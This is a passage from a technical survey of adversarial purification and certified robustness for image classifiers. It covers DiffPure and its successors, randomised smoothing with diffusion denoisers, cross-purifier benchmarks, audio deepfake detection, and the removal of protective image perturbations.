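Satisfying the theorem's conditions does not prove that a purifier is vulnerable. A purifier that ignores its input and generates a random image satisfies them, yet its gradient is zero, so an attack cannot change its results. Such a purifier is useless for classification, but it meets the same conditions as one that an attack can defeat. Distinguishing the two would require showing how much Q can rise within the perturbation budget.

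The claim that the attack targets the purifier rather than the classifier is also misleading. By the chain rule, the attack's gradient is the product of the purifier's Jacobian and the classifier's gradient, so the attack needs both. The theorem does correctly imply that a purifier cannot be treated as a fixed barrier in front of the classifier, but the evidence that DiffPure is weak comes from the experiments.

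### Smooth changes under a perceptual limit

With voting, DiffPure kept some of its accuracy under ordinary ℓ∞ attacks. Kassis and colleagues thought this was because such attacks often change neighbouring pixels very differently, and the added noise easily drowns out these changes. They therefore tested an attack in which neighbouring pixels tend to shift together.

This attack limits the change to an image with LPIPS instead of a fixed norm budget. LPIPS uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two images look to a person. Kassis and colleagues set the limit at 0.05, a value they took from earlier research on visually similar images.

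DiffPure with a WideResNet-70-16 kept 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with a vote over 128 runs. On ImageNet, its accuracy fell to 0% with all three classifiers tested, using votes over eight runs. Combining DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier did not help, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.78%.

The Gaussian example suggests why smooth changes survive. Natural images vary much more in their broad patterns of light and colour than in fine, random-looking texture. A diffusion purifier keeps most of a change to the broad patterns, even when it removes nearly all of a change to the fine texture.

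The 3.13% is not directly comparable with the 39.45% under the ℓ∞ attack, because the two tests use different limits and different numbers of votes. A smooth change may exceed 8/255 in many pixels and still look minor. The result shows that robustness within an ℓ∞ budget does not carry over to this kind of change, which undermines DiffPure's original claim to protect against unseen attacks. The severity of the failure depends partly on whether people would agree that LPIPS keeps the changes small, which Kassis and colleagues did not test in a new study with human judges.

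### Guided and repeated purification

GDMP is designed to avoid the trade-off over noise by moving the image slightly towards the input at every step of the reverse process. This guidance lets the defender add more noise without losing the subject of the picture, but it can also restore the attacker's perturbation, which is part of the input. Lee and Kim measured this effect on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

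| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Pixel error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance improved clean accuracy but greatly reduced robust accuracy. The drop in robust accuracy barely appeared under BPDA, because BPDA does not account for how the purifier's output depends on the input.

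MimicDiffusion, a later method, starts from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance. Its designers reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10. Kassis and colleagues found that the original evaluation had not computed gradients through the guidance. With those gradients included, accuracy was 25.78% with a vote over 128 runs, and 2.73% when one failed run in 128 made the whole image count as a failure. The single-failure rule is very strict, but even with voting, MimicDiffusion did worse than DiffPure had with a vote over ten runs on a larger classifier.

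Adding DiffPure to an adversarially trained classifier also gave conflicting results. Nie and colleagues found that the combination improved robustness under AutoAttack, but Lee and Kim found that it reduced robustness under PGD with EOT. One adversarially trained network kept 69.03% accuracy alone, 58.24% with 100 steps of noise and 52.97% with 200. The network had learned to handle small perturbations, but it had not trained on purified images, which lose some real detail and contain invented detail.

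Lee and Kim had more success with repeated purification. Their method purifies an image eight times, using a little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones, and combines ten runs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it kept 55.82% accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10, nine points more than DiffPure but about ten points less than adversarial training. On ImageNet at 4/255, it kept 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 they compared. They reported the lowest accuracy among several shortened versions of the process, but they did not have exact gradients or score repeated submissions. Their figures would therefore probably be lower under the tests in *DiffBreak*.

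### Training the diffusion model on attacks

If diffusion models are poor at removing adversarial perturbations, training them to do so is an obvious remedy. The adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM) learns to map noised adversarial images back to the clean originals, whereas a standard diffusion model only learns to reverse Gaussian noise. ADBM's evaluation, which its developers designed, uses 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples, making it a much stronger test than the one first used on DiffPure.

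*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* proposes a similar method, adversarial denoising diffusion training. It alternates between two steps:

1. Freeze the diffusion model and classifier, and find a perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel the restored image.
2. Train the diffusion model to restore the clean image despite that perturbation.

A diffusion model is trained to remove Gaussian noise, so the method first reshapes the perturbation to make its values look more Gaussian. The paper reports consistent improvements across several diffusion methods, datasets and attacks, all in the developers' own tests. *DiffBreak* later reduced DiffPure's accuracy by about 25 points more than the same group's evaluation had. It used a rule that counts the defence as failing if any of 20 purifications fails. That comparison concerns DiffPure without the extra training,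 but it suggests that the improvements also need testing with exact gradients.

The method resembles the autoencoder that Vaishnavi and colleagues trained against adaptive attacks. It loses part of DiffPure's advantage because the diffusion model now learns from a particular classifier and kind of attack. The training attack is also computed using a single restoration step, while the finished defence may take many, so a perturbation designed for the whole process may differ from those seen in training.

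Among newer purifiers, *NADD* (2026) proposes amplifying the noise, which would have to overcome the loss of natural detail that limited DiffPure at high noise levels. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports its own tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet, using AutoAttack with full gradients to allow comparison with adversarial training. The paper acknowledges earlier evidence that PGD with EOT is more effective than AutoAttack against diffusion purifiers. A high AutoAttack score alone would therefore be weak evidence of robustness, especially if the test does not account for repeated submissions.

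## Denoising with a certified guarantee

Robust accuracy measured with one attack can fall when someone finds a better one. Randomised smoothing gives an accuracy figure that no attack within preset limits can lower. The system makes many copies of an input x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent label. If that label is common enough among the noisy copies, a sufficiently small change to x cannot alter the result.

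The certified radius is the distance within which the label cannot change. Certified accuracy at a radius r is the percentage of test images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

### The certified radius

Suppose the classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy of x with probability at least p_A, and p_A is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

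R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can change the most probable label. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. With p_A = 0.9 the radius would be 0.64, and with p_A = 0.6 only 0.13.

The proof works because the attacker has to choose the perturbation δ before the system adds its noise. The perturbation only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily, so a label that is very common in one cannot be rare in the other.

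To find the exact limit, Cohen and colleagues considered every possible classifier that gives the winning label to a share p_A of the first cloud, and looked for the one that gives it to the smallest share of the second. This worst classifier divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The winning label's probability at x + δ is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below R. In the example with R = 1.16, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves the winning label with a probability of at least 91%, and one of length 1 leaves it with at least 63%.

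No classifier with the same p_A can do worse than this worst case, so the proof uses only p_A. It holds for any function of the noisy image, deterministic or random, including a purifier g followed by a classifier f. The certificate is valid even if the purifier blurs the image, adds false detail or misses the data manifold altogether, so the guarantee does not depend on the manifold hypothesis. Better denoising raises p_A, which enlarges the radius. If the denoising is poor enough, there is no certificate.

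The theorem also covers DiffPure, which adds Gaussian noise and then applies a random function. With 100 forward steps, its noise is equivalent to σ ≈ 0.17 for pixel values between 0 and 1. If the right label won 99% of a very large vote, the certified ℓ2 radius would be about 0.39. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so the theorem is consistent with DiffPure's failures under strong attacks at that budget.

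### How many samples a certificate needs

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most likely label, then 100,000 new copies to calculate a lower confidence bound on its probability. The chance of a false certificate for an image was at most 0.1%.

The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the confidence bound is only 0.001^(1/n). The largest possible radius therefore grows slowly, from 1.50σ with 100 samples to 3.20σ with 10,000 and 3.81σ with 100,000.

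On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti GPU, certification took 15 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for one ImageNet image. Predicting a label without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds for 100 noisy copies of an ImageNet image. The system abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. The certificate rules out a wrong label but not an abstention, and an attacker can exploit this. A perturbation slightly shorter than R may bring the winning label's probability close to one half, and the system will then usually abstain.

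### Denoised smoothing

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the noise has a length of about 28, compared with a certified radius of 1.16 in the example. Ordinary classifiers perform badly on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained new classifiers on them.

In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) kept the existing classifier and put a denoiser in front of it. This denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender adds, whose distribution is known exactly, whereas the denoisers in MagNet and the guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues have to remove the attacker's perturbation.

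Salman and colleagues trained some denoisers to minimise pixel error and others on a stability loss, which is small when the classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one. The stability loss gave higher certified accuracy, even though it left strange artefacts in the images. Liao and colleagues had also found that pixel error was a poor guide to classification. When the classifier was hidden, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser with other classifiers instead.

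The table gives certified accuracy for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| System | CIFAR-10, r = 0.25 | CIFAR-10, r = 0.5 | ImageNet, r = 0.5 | ImageNet, r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 7% | 3% | 4% | 0% |
| With denoiser, classifier hidden | 45% | 20% | 31% | 12% |
| With denoiser, classifier known | 56% | 41% | 33% | 14% |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 59% | 45% | 52% | 39% |

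On CIFAR-10 the denoiser worked nearly as well as retraining the classifier, but on ImageNet it worked much worse than retraining. Salman and colleagues also used denoisers to certify labels from four commercial image-recognition services without access to their models. To save money, they took only 100 noisy copies per image at σ = 0.25, so they could not certify a radius above 0.38 at the usual confidence level.

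### One step of a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a much stronger denoiser. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined existing diffusion models with existing classifiers and trained nothing. They only had to match the two kinds of noise. Smoothing produces x + σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise, while a diffusion model expects √α · x + √(1−α) · z. Multiplying the smoothed image by √α makes them agree when

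σ² = (1−α)/α

For σ = 0.5, this gives α = 0.8. The diffusion model then estimates the clean image in a single pass, and the classifier labels the result.

Running the full reverse process gave sharper images than a single pass but lower accuracy, because its random steps add details that may belong to a different object. The single-pass estimate is blurry but mostly faithful. Randomness seems to matter more than the number of steps, because a deterministic method with 18 steps did better than the single pass. At σ = 1.0, the deterministic method raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 network evaluations per image instead of one.

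Training the denoiser at many noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier was 72.3% accurate after denoising by a standard diffusion model, and 60.1% accurate after denoising by one trained only at that level.

Each certificate still took a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second, so the 100,000 samples for one certificate took about two minutes. On ImageNet they used 10,000 samples and reported 1.5 seconds per image with batches of 32. At that rate, one certificate would take about four hours, or about eight minutes if the 1.5 seconds covers a whole batch.

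### DensePure

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, returned to the random reverse process and added a second vote. For each noisy copy, DensePure does the following:

1. It runs the reverse process 40 times with different random numbers, taking 10 steps each time.
2. It classifies the 40 resulting images.
3. It counts the most frequent of the 40 labels as the label of that noisy copy.

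Smoothing then treats this whole procedure as the classifier. The procedure relies on the Bayes formula for diffusion purifiers, which implies that the reverse process samples natural images close to the noisy input. A single sample may show the wrong class even when the right class has most of the probability, so a vote across samples is used to identify the most probable class. Taking more steps lowered certified accuracy without the vote but raised it with the vote.

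DensePure needs 400 network evaluations for each noisy copy, or four million for a certificate based on 10,000 copies. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the heavy computation and report that a setting that takes less computation, with 10 runs of two steps, still certifies some images.

### The highest certified accuracies

More recent work adapts the classifier to the denoiser's mistakes. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) trains the classifier on denoised images but leaves out those that no longer resemble their original class, because learning from them would harm its accuracy on other images. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) instead look for the noise that the diffusion model handles worst. They change the noise to raise the classification loss,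 denoise the image and train the classifier on the result.

The tables compare certified accuracies. Most methods use different values of σ for small and large radii, so a single system may not achieve every figure in a method's row.

| CIFAR-10 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
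| The same, classifier fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

| ImageNet | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DensePure | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
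| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues claim the best results to date. This is plausible for the larger radii on CIFAR-10, where they certified more images than Carlini and colleagues despite using a smaller classifier. On ImageNet, they compared their method only with that of Carlini and colleagues and tested 100 images, which gives a sampling error of about five points either way. Their ImageNet results all differ from DensePure's by less than that.

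Two papers focus on reducing the computation needed for certification. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as locally linear. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images by sampling takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. It instead trains a second network to predict the result, then corrects the predictions using a calibration set so that the radii are valid with high probability. Calibration of this kind normally assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration data, and an attacker has an incentive to choose inputs that don't.

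### What the radius leaves out

The guarantee is for ℓ2 perturbations and becomes weak when converted to ℓ∞. Changing all n pixel values by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√n, so a certified radius R only covers ℓ∞ perturbations of up to R/√n. For R = 1.16, that is about 5/255 on CIFAR-10, where n is 3,072. On ImageNet, where n is 150,528, it is about 0.8/255, less than one brightness step. Certifying the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table.

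A better proof cannot remove this limit without more information about the classifier. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any perturbation longer than R, some classifier with the same p_A would change its label. Larger images tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable, which allows a larger σ, but the ImageNet results above use a σ of at most 1.

Many changes that people would barely notice also fall outside the radius. Brightening a whole ImageNet picture by three steps out of 255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 4.6, and slightly rotating or shifting the picture can produce a much longer one. The smoothed classifier may well handle such changes correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

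### The dispute over certificates

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate shows that a label is stable, but the label may be wrong, and an adversarial example can have its own certificate. They also warn that published radii help attackers by showing them where not to search, and that users who trust a "guarantee" may neglect other protections.

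Cullen and colleagues' point about certified adversarial examples needs a qualification. If a received image has a certified radius of 1, every image within that distance has the same label, including the original if the attacker's change was shorter than 1. The certificate therefore rules out such a change as the cause of the label. They accept that the label stays constant when the attacker respects the limit, but a defender usually cannot know whether the attacker did.

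*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) proposes a way to adjust the denoising to each image without losing the guarantee. But it acknowledges that smoothing can still certify only against small attacks and reduces the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that certification ends the cycle in which each new attack defeats the last defence. They also regard resistance to small norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses. The record of purifiers supports the first claim. DiffPure's reported accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points within a year, whereas the certified accuracies from 2019 still hold. The sparse-coding certificate also still holds, though within a much smaller radius.

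Mangal and colleagues also concede that few practitioners use certified defences and that researchers often test sampling methods on only 1% of the ImageNet validation set. These methods classify thousands of noisy copies of each input they certify, and that computation is easier to justify for a one-off test of a defence than for a system in service.

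## Tests of several purifiers under the same conditions

Accuracies from separate papers are hard to compare because the papers use different data, budgets and attacks. A few studies have run the same tests on several purifiers. They cover filters, image compressors and diffusion models fairly well, but none tests sparse coding.

### Deleting part of a known perturbation

In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) sort defences by where they remove the perturbation. Spatial defences, such as MagNet and Defense-GAN, work on the pixels. Frequency defences, such as JPEG compression, split the image into coarse and fine patterns and weaken some, usually the fine ones. Latent defences work on a network's internal features. Niu and colleagues put the guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues in this group, along with the sparse coding of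 Sun and colleagues.

To find out how much a defence has to remove, they attacked a ResNet-152 on 10,000 ImageNet images, then deleted part of each perturbation and left the image itself intact. No real purifier can do this, because it does not know which part of its input is the perturbation. The results for the three kinds of deletion were:

- **Pixels.** Deleting a random 80% of a single-step perturbation of 8/255 raised accuracy from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean images.
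- **Frequencies.** Under PGD at 8/255, deleting any one of four frequency bands left accuracy at 2% or less. Deleting the coarse band and two of the three fine bands raised it to 70%.
- **Latent features.** Deleting 75% of the change that PGD caused in an autoencoder's features raised accuracy to about 48%.

Niu and colleagues conclude that perturbations are redundant and that a defence should treat coarse and fine patterns together, but the pixel result may simply reflect how fragile an ordinary ImageNet classifier is. A random fifth of a perturbation shifts a linear score about a fifth as much as the whole, so a random fifth of an 8/255 perturbation should do about as much damage as a complete one of 1.6/255. When Niu and colleagues tested complete single-step perturbations of 1/255 and 2/255, accuracy was 16.4% and 11%, close to the 17% above. With a classifier this fragile, a purifier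 has to remove nearly all of an 8/255 perturbation.

They also compared five existing preprocessors with their own, which compresses coarse and fine features separately. Under PGD at 8/255, accuracy was 7% to 27% with the existing preprocessors and 53.7% with the new one. These attacks were almost certainly computed without accounting for the defences. An adversarially trained classifier in the same comparison scored up to 46.8% under attack, higher than its 45.4% on clean images, which would be very unlikely if the attack had targeted it.

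In a separate adaptive test at 4/255, the new preprocessor kept 58.7%, close to its 59.0% in the main comparison. But the test was weak because the attack had to produce one randomly chosen label out of 1,000, which is much harder than causing any mistake.

### Mapping how purifiers respond to noise

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, published in July 2026, studied two smoothing filters, JPEG and five diffusion purifiers. It mapped each purifier's response in three steps:

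1. Purify a clean image ten times and average the outputs to get a baseline.
2. Raise or lower every pixel value at random by 16/255, purify the result ten times, average the outputs and subtract the baseline. Do this for five random patterns.
3. Label each pixel value "purified" if none of the five differences exceeds 2/255. Label it "smooth" if all five exceed 2/255 and have the same sign, although the added noise had both signs. Label it "sensitive" otherwise.

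The study's finding that purifiers seldom restore the original input is based on the maps, which contained more "smooth" areas than "purified" ones. If purifiers restored the original, most pixel values would be "purified".

Some of the "smooth" labels may be due to chance. All five differences use the same baseline, so they share a sign whenever that baseline is the highest or lowest of the six averages. For a randomised purifier, this would happen a third of the time even if the noise had no effect. The differences must also exceed 2/255, so the problem matters most where a purifier's output varies a lot between runs. The maps measure responses to random noise, which may differ from responses to a perturbation designed to survive purification.

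According to the same study, BPDA with the identity works poorly on diffusion purifiers because they change even clean images substantially. An experiment in *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) helps test this explanation. They attacked several image compressors on ImageNet at 4/255, using either BPDA with the identity or gradients through the compressor. For JPEG, the fall in accuracy with the identity was 84% as large as the fall with gradients, which they computed from a smooth approximation. For a neural compressor trained to fill in realistic detail, it was only 21% as large. That compressor is not a diffusion model, so BPDA's weakness probably comes from the invented detail.

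### Attacks that carry over between purifiers

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also tested whether an attack on one purifier works against others. The attacker ran 40 steps of PGD, with five EOT samples per step, through a diffusion purifier shortened to three denoising steps. The resulting images went to eight other purifiers that the attacker had no access to. All of them protected the same ordinary ResNet-50, which the attacker knew.

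The table gives accuracy on 500 images that the undefended classifier labelled correctly, at an attack budget of 4/255. The BPDA attack also ran the shortened purifier forwards but replaced its gradient with the identity. DCDefense is the method from *Divide and Conquer* (2025).

| Purifier | Clean | PGD on classifier alone | BPDA | PGD through shortened purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 87.0% | 68.6% | 22.4% | 5.8% |
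| Gaussian noise and filter | 89.0% | 67.2% | 18.2% | 3.8% |
| JPEG | 89.4% | 80.6% | 45.8% | 17.8% |
| DiffPure | 95.2% | 94.0% | 84.2% | 36.4% |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.4% | 75.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| ContrastDiff | 95.4% | 95.0% | 84.2% | 42.0% |
| DCDefense | 95.6% | 94.0% | 77.4% | 30.4% |
| SSNI | 97.8% | 93.8% | 36.0% | 8.8% |

The eight purifiers averaged about 84% accuracy when the attack ignored purification and about 21% when it went through the shortened purifier. At 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was only 2.2%. The figures at 4/255 are upper limits too, since doubling the number of EOT samples lowered DiffPure's accuracy by another four points.

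Attacks transferred much less well in the other direction. Perturbations made through the mean filter reduced accuracy with the Gaussian filter to 0%, but accuracy with DiffPure stayed at 92.6%. According to the study, this is because a weak purifier leaves many pixels open to attack, so the perturbation depends on changes that a stronger purifier removes.

These results are bad for any defence that keeps its purifier secret or picks one at random, as MagNet did. An attacker can build a substitute from a public diffusion model and may not need to know which purifier is in use. But the attacker in this test had the exact classifier, which is a large advantage, and the study did not measure how well the attacks would transfer without it. The study also lists GAN and VAE purifiers but does not test any.

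### Accuracy and running time

The compressors that Räber and colleagues tested are closely related to the variational autoencoder. Training balances the length of the compressed code, the difference between the output and the original and, in some models, realism, which measures how closely the outputs as a group resemble natural images. A decoder trained for realism might replace a tree's lost texture with plausible new leaves.

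Two of the models, MRIC and CRDR, have adjustable realism. HiFiC is a more realistic counterpart of Hyperprior. The table gives accuracy with a ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet images and under the most effective attack tried at 4/255, mostly with ten steps.

| Compressor | Clean, low realism | Attacked, low realism | Clean, high realism | Attacked, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 5.2% | – | – |
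| Hyperprior and HiFiC | 78.7% | 1.0% | 61.5% | 11.8% |
| MRIC | 52.8% | 26.7% | 63.1% | 39.0% |
| CRDR | 46.0% | 16.3% | 61.7% | 34.5% |

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. It kept 78.9% accuracy under 400 steps of white-box PGD, about the same as when Räber and colleagues replaced its gradients with a random vector. Accuracy fell to 1.0% when they trained another network to imitate the compressor and used that network's gradients instead.

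High realism gave higher robust accuracy than low realism in every pair. Better clean accuracy accounts for only part of the gain for MRIC and CRDR. Under 400 steps of PGD, CRDR kept 31% of its clean accuracy with high realism and 17% with low realism.

Compression is also much faster than diffusion. Räber and colleagues report that CRDR took 1.5 seconds for 100 images, while Lee and Kim's repeated diffusion purification took over an hour. They call the two methods similarly robust, with 35.9% accuracy for CRDR and 42.2% for the diffusion method at 4/255. This comparison is unreliable because the diffusion figure comes from Lee and Kim's own paper. With 400 attack steps instead of ten, realistic CRDR's accuracy was only 19.2%.

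Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, measured the accuracy and running time of seven purifiers on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. They designed a separate attack for each defence and reported running time as a multiple of the time the classifier takes alone. Most of the purifiers adjust the image by gradient descent to improve some objective, and only the score-based denoiser uses a generative model of images.

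| What the purifier does | Running time | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based denoising | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Makes predictions for two altered copies agree | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Takes one step guided by an auxiliary network | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Makes the image look unattacked to a detector | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
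| Restores structure learned from natural images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Raises the classifier's loss over all classes | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the predicted class | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

The last four purifiers protected classifiers that were already robust. None of them improved robust accuracy, and three slightly reduced it. Räber and colleagues likewise found that putting CRDR in front of eleven robust classifiers reduced the accuracy of all eleven.

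The score-based denoiser did help an ordinary classifier, but its developers had tested it with BPDA, using the identity to approximate the denoiser's gradient. Croce and colleagues computed the real gradients, averaged them over 200 random runs, and cut accuracy to half the reported figure with only ten attack steps.

Some original results were too high because AutoAttack, by default, returns the unaltered image when it cannot fool a classifier. Testers who ran AutoAttack on a robust classifier and passed the results to a purifier were therefore testing the purifier mostly on clean images. For the purifier that restores natural structure, this method gave 67.0% accuracy. Transferring the strongest perturbations found, whether or not they had fooled the classifier, gave 63.9%, and attacking the purifier directly gave 58.4%.

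*Divide and Conquer* ran its adaptive attacks on only 512 images, as Nie and colleagues had for DiffPure, because the attacks take so much computation. At 50% accuracy, the sampling error for that many images is about two percentage points either way, which is larger than many of the improvements that papers on purifiers report.

### Adversarial training at the same budget

The recent paper *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares purifiers with adversarial training, using images from the same source and the same 4/255 budget for both. Under white-box PGD, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 67.8% accuracy, and three larger or newer architectures kept 58.0% to 85.8%. The best purifier, used with an ordinary ResNet-50, kept only 42.0%, even though the attacker had no access to the purifier.

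The comparison somewhat favours adversarial training. The test used only images that every classifier labelled correctly, which hides the loss of clean accuracy, and PGD ran for ten steps instead of 40. The 26-point gap between the two ResNet-50 systems is still large. Attacks on one adversarially trained classifier also transferred less to the others, fooling them on an average of 5.8% of images.

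Diffusion purifiers designed in 2026 may have narrowed the gap. *NADD* reports a 47-fold reduction in running time, and higher accuracy than adversarial training under AutoAttack but lower accuracy under PGD. The PGD result is more informative because AutoAttack has repeatedly overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers. However, adversarial training has the advantage of preparing for the norm used in the test.

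### Audio deepfakes and vision-language models

Purification has an extra difficulty when the classifier is used to detect synthetic speech. An attacker adds a slight perturbation to a fake recording so that the detector accepts it as real. A purifier that makes the recording sound more natural may remove the perturbation, but it may also remove the flaws that reveal the fake.

Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, trained a diffusion model on both real and fake speech to reduce this problem. Their method, DGAP, first purifies a recording lightly and measures how far the detector's score falls. If the fall is unusually large, DGAP purifies the original recording more strongly; otherwise it passes the original on unchanged.

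The study compared DGAP with nine other defences. It measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects real speech. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%. When attackers did not know about the defence, an ℓ∞ attack on one detector, AASIST, gave an equal error rate of 61.9% without a defence, 9.2% with DiffPure and 4.3% with DGAP.

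The adaptive attack used BPDA with the identity and eight EOT samples per step. The table gives error rates for five of the systems tested.

| Defence | AASIST, clean | AASIST, attacked | RawGAT-ST, clean | RawGAT-ST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 64.2% | 0.8% | 23.3% |
| Rounding the signal | 3.3% | 16.7% | 0.8% | 20.0% |
| Band-pass filter | 1.7% | 23.3% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| DiffPure | 2.5% | 26.7% | 4.2% | 14.2% |
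| DGAP | 0.0% | 25.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |

Simple rounding did best on AASIST under attack. On RawGAT-ST, DGAP led DiffPure and the filter by one recording in 120. The attack had adapted to keep the fall in the detector's score just below DGAP's threshold, so DGAP strongly purified only about a third of the attacked recordings, down from over 90%. BPDA with the identity is also a poor attack on diffusion models, so exact gradients would probably raise the error rates of DiffPure and DGAP further.

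DGAP is also slow. On average it took 8 to 15 seconds for an ordinary recording and 31 to 52 seconds for an attacked one, depending on the detector.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested adversarially trained image encoders, but no purifiers, in models that answer questions about images. With perturbations of up to 4/255, a white-box attack succeeded on 35.0% of questions with an ordinary encoder and on 13% to 14% with adversarially trained ones. To be competitive, a purifier in front of the ordinary encoder would have to match those lower rates under an adaptive attack.

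### Removing protective perturbations

Some owners add adversarial perturbations to their pictures before publishing them, to stop others from editing the pictures with diffusion models or training a model to copy an artist's style. Someone who wants to do either can use a purifier to remove this protection. GridPure is a version of DiffPure adapted for this purpose.

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested two new purifiers against six kinds of protection on 2,100 editing tasks. The more effective one, EditorClean, adds a little noise to the picture and has an image-editing model reconstruct it. Purifying the protected pictures before editing them brought the edits 3 to 6 decibels closer to edits of the unprotected originals, reducing the mean squared pixel error by roughly 50% to 75%. Neither purifier needed protected pictures for training or any knowledge of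 how the protection worked.

Purifiers are much more effective at removing an owner's protective perturbation than at defending a classifier. The owner has to choose the perturbation before publication, usually by optimising it against one particular editing model, and cannot change it afterwards. Someone who wants to remove it can later choose any purifier and try several. The owner is therefore in the same position as an attacker who does not know about the purifier, and purifiers resist that kind of attack best.
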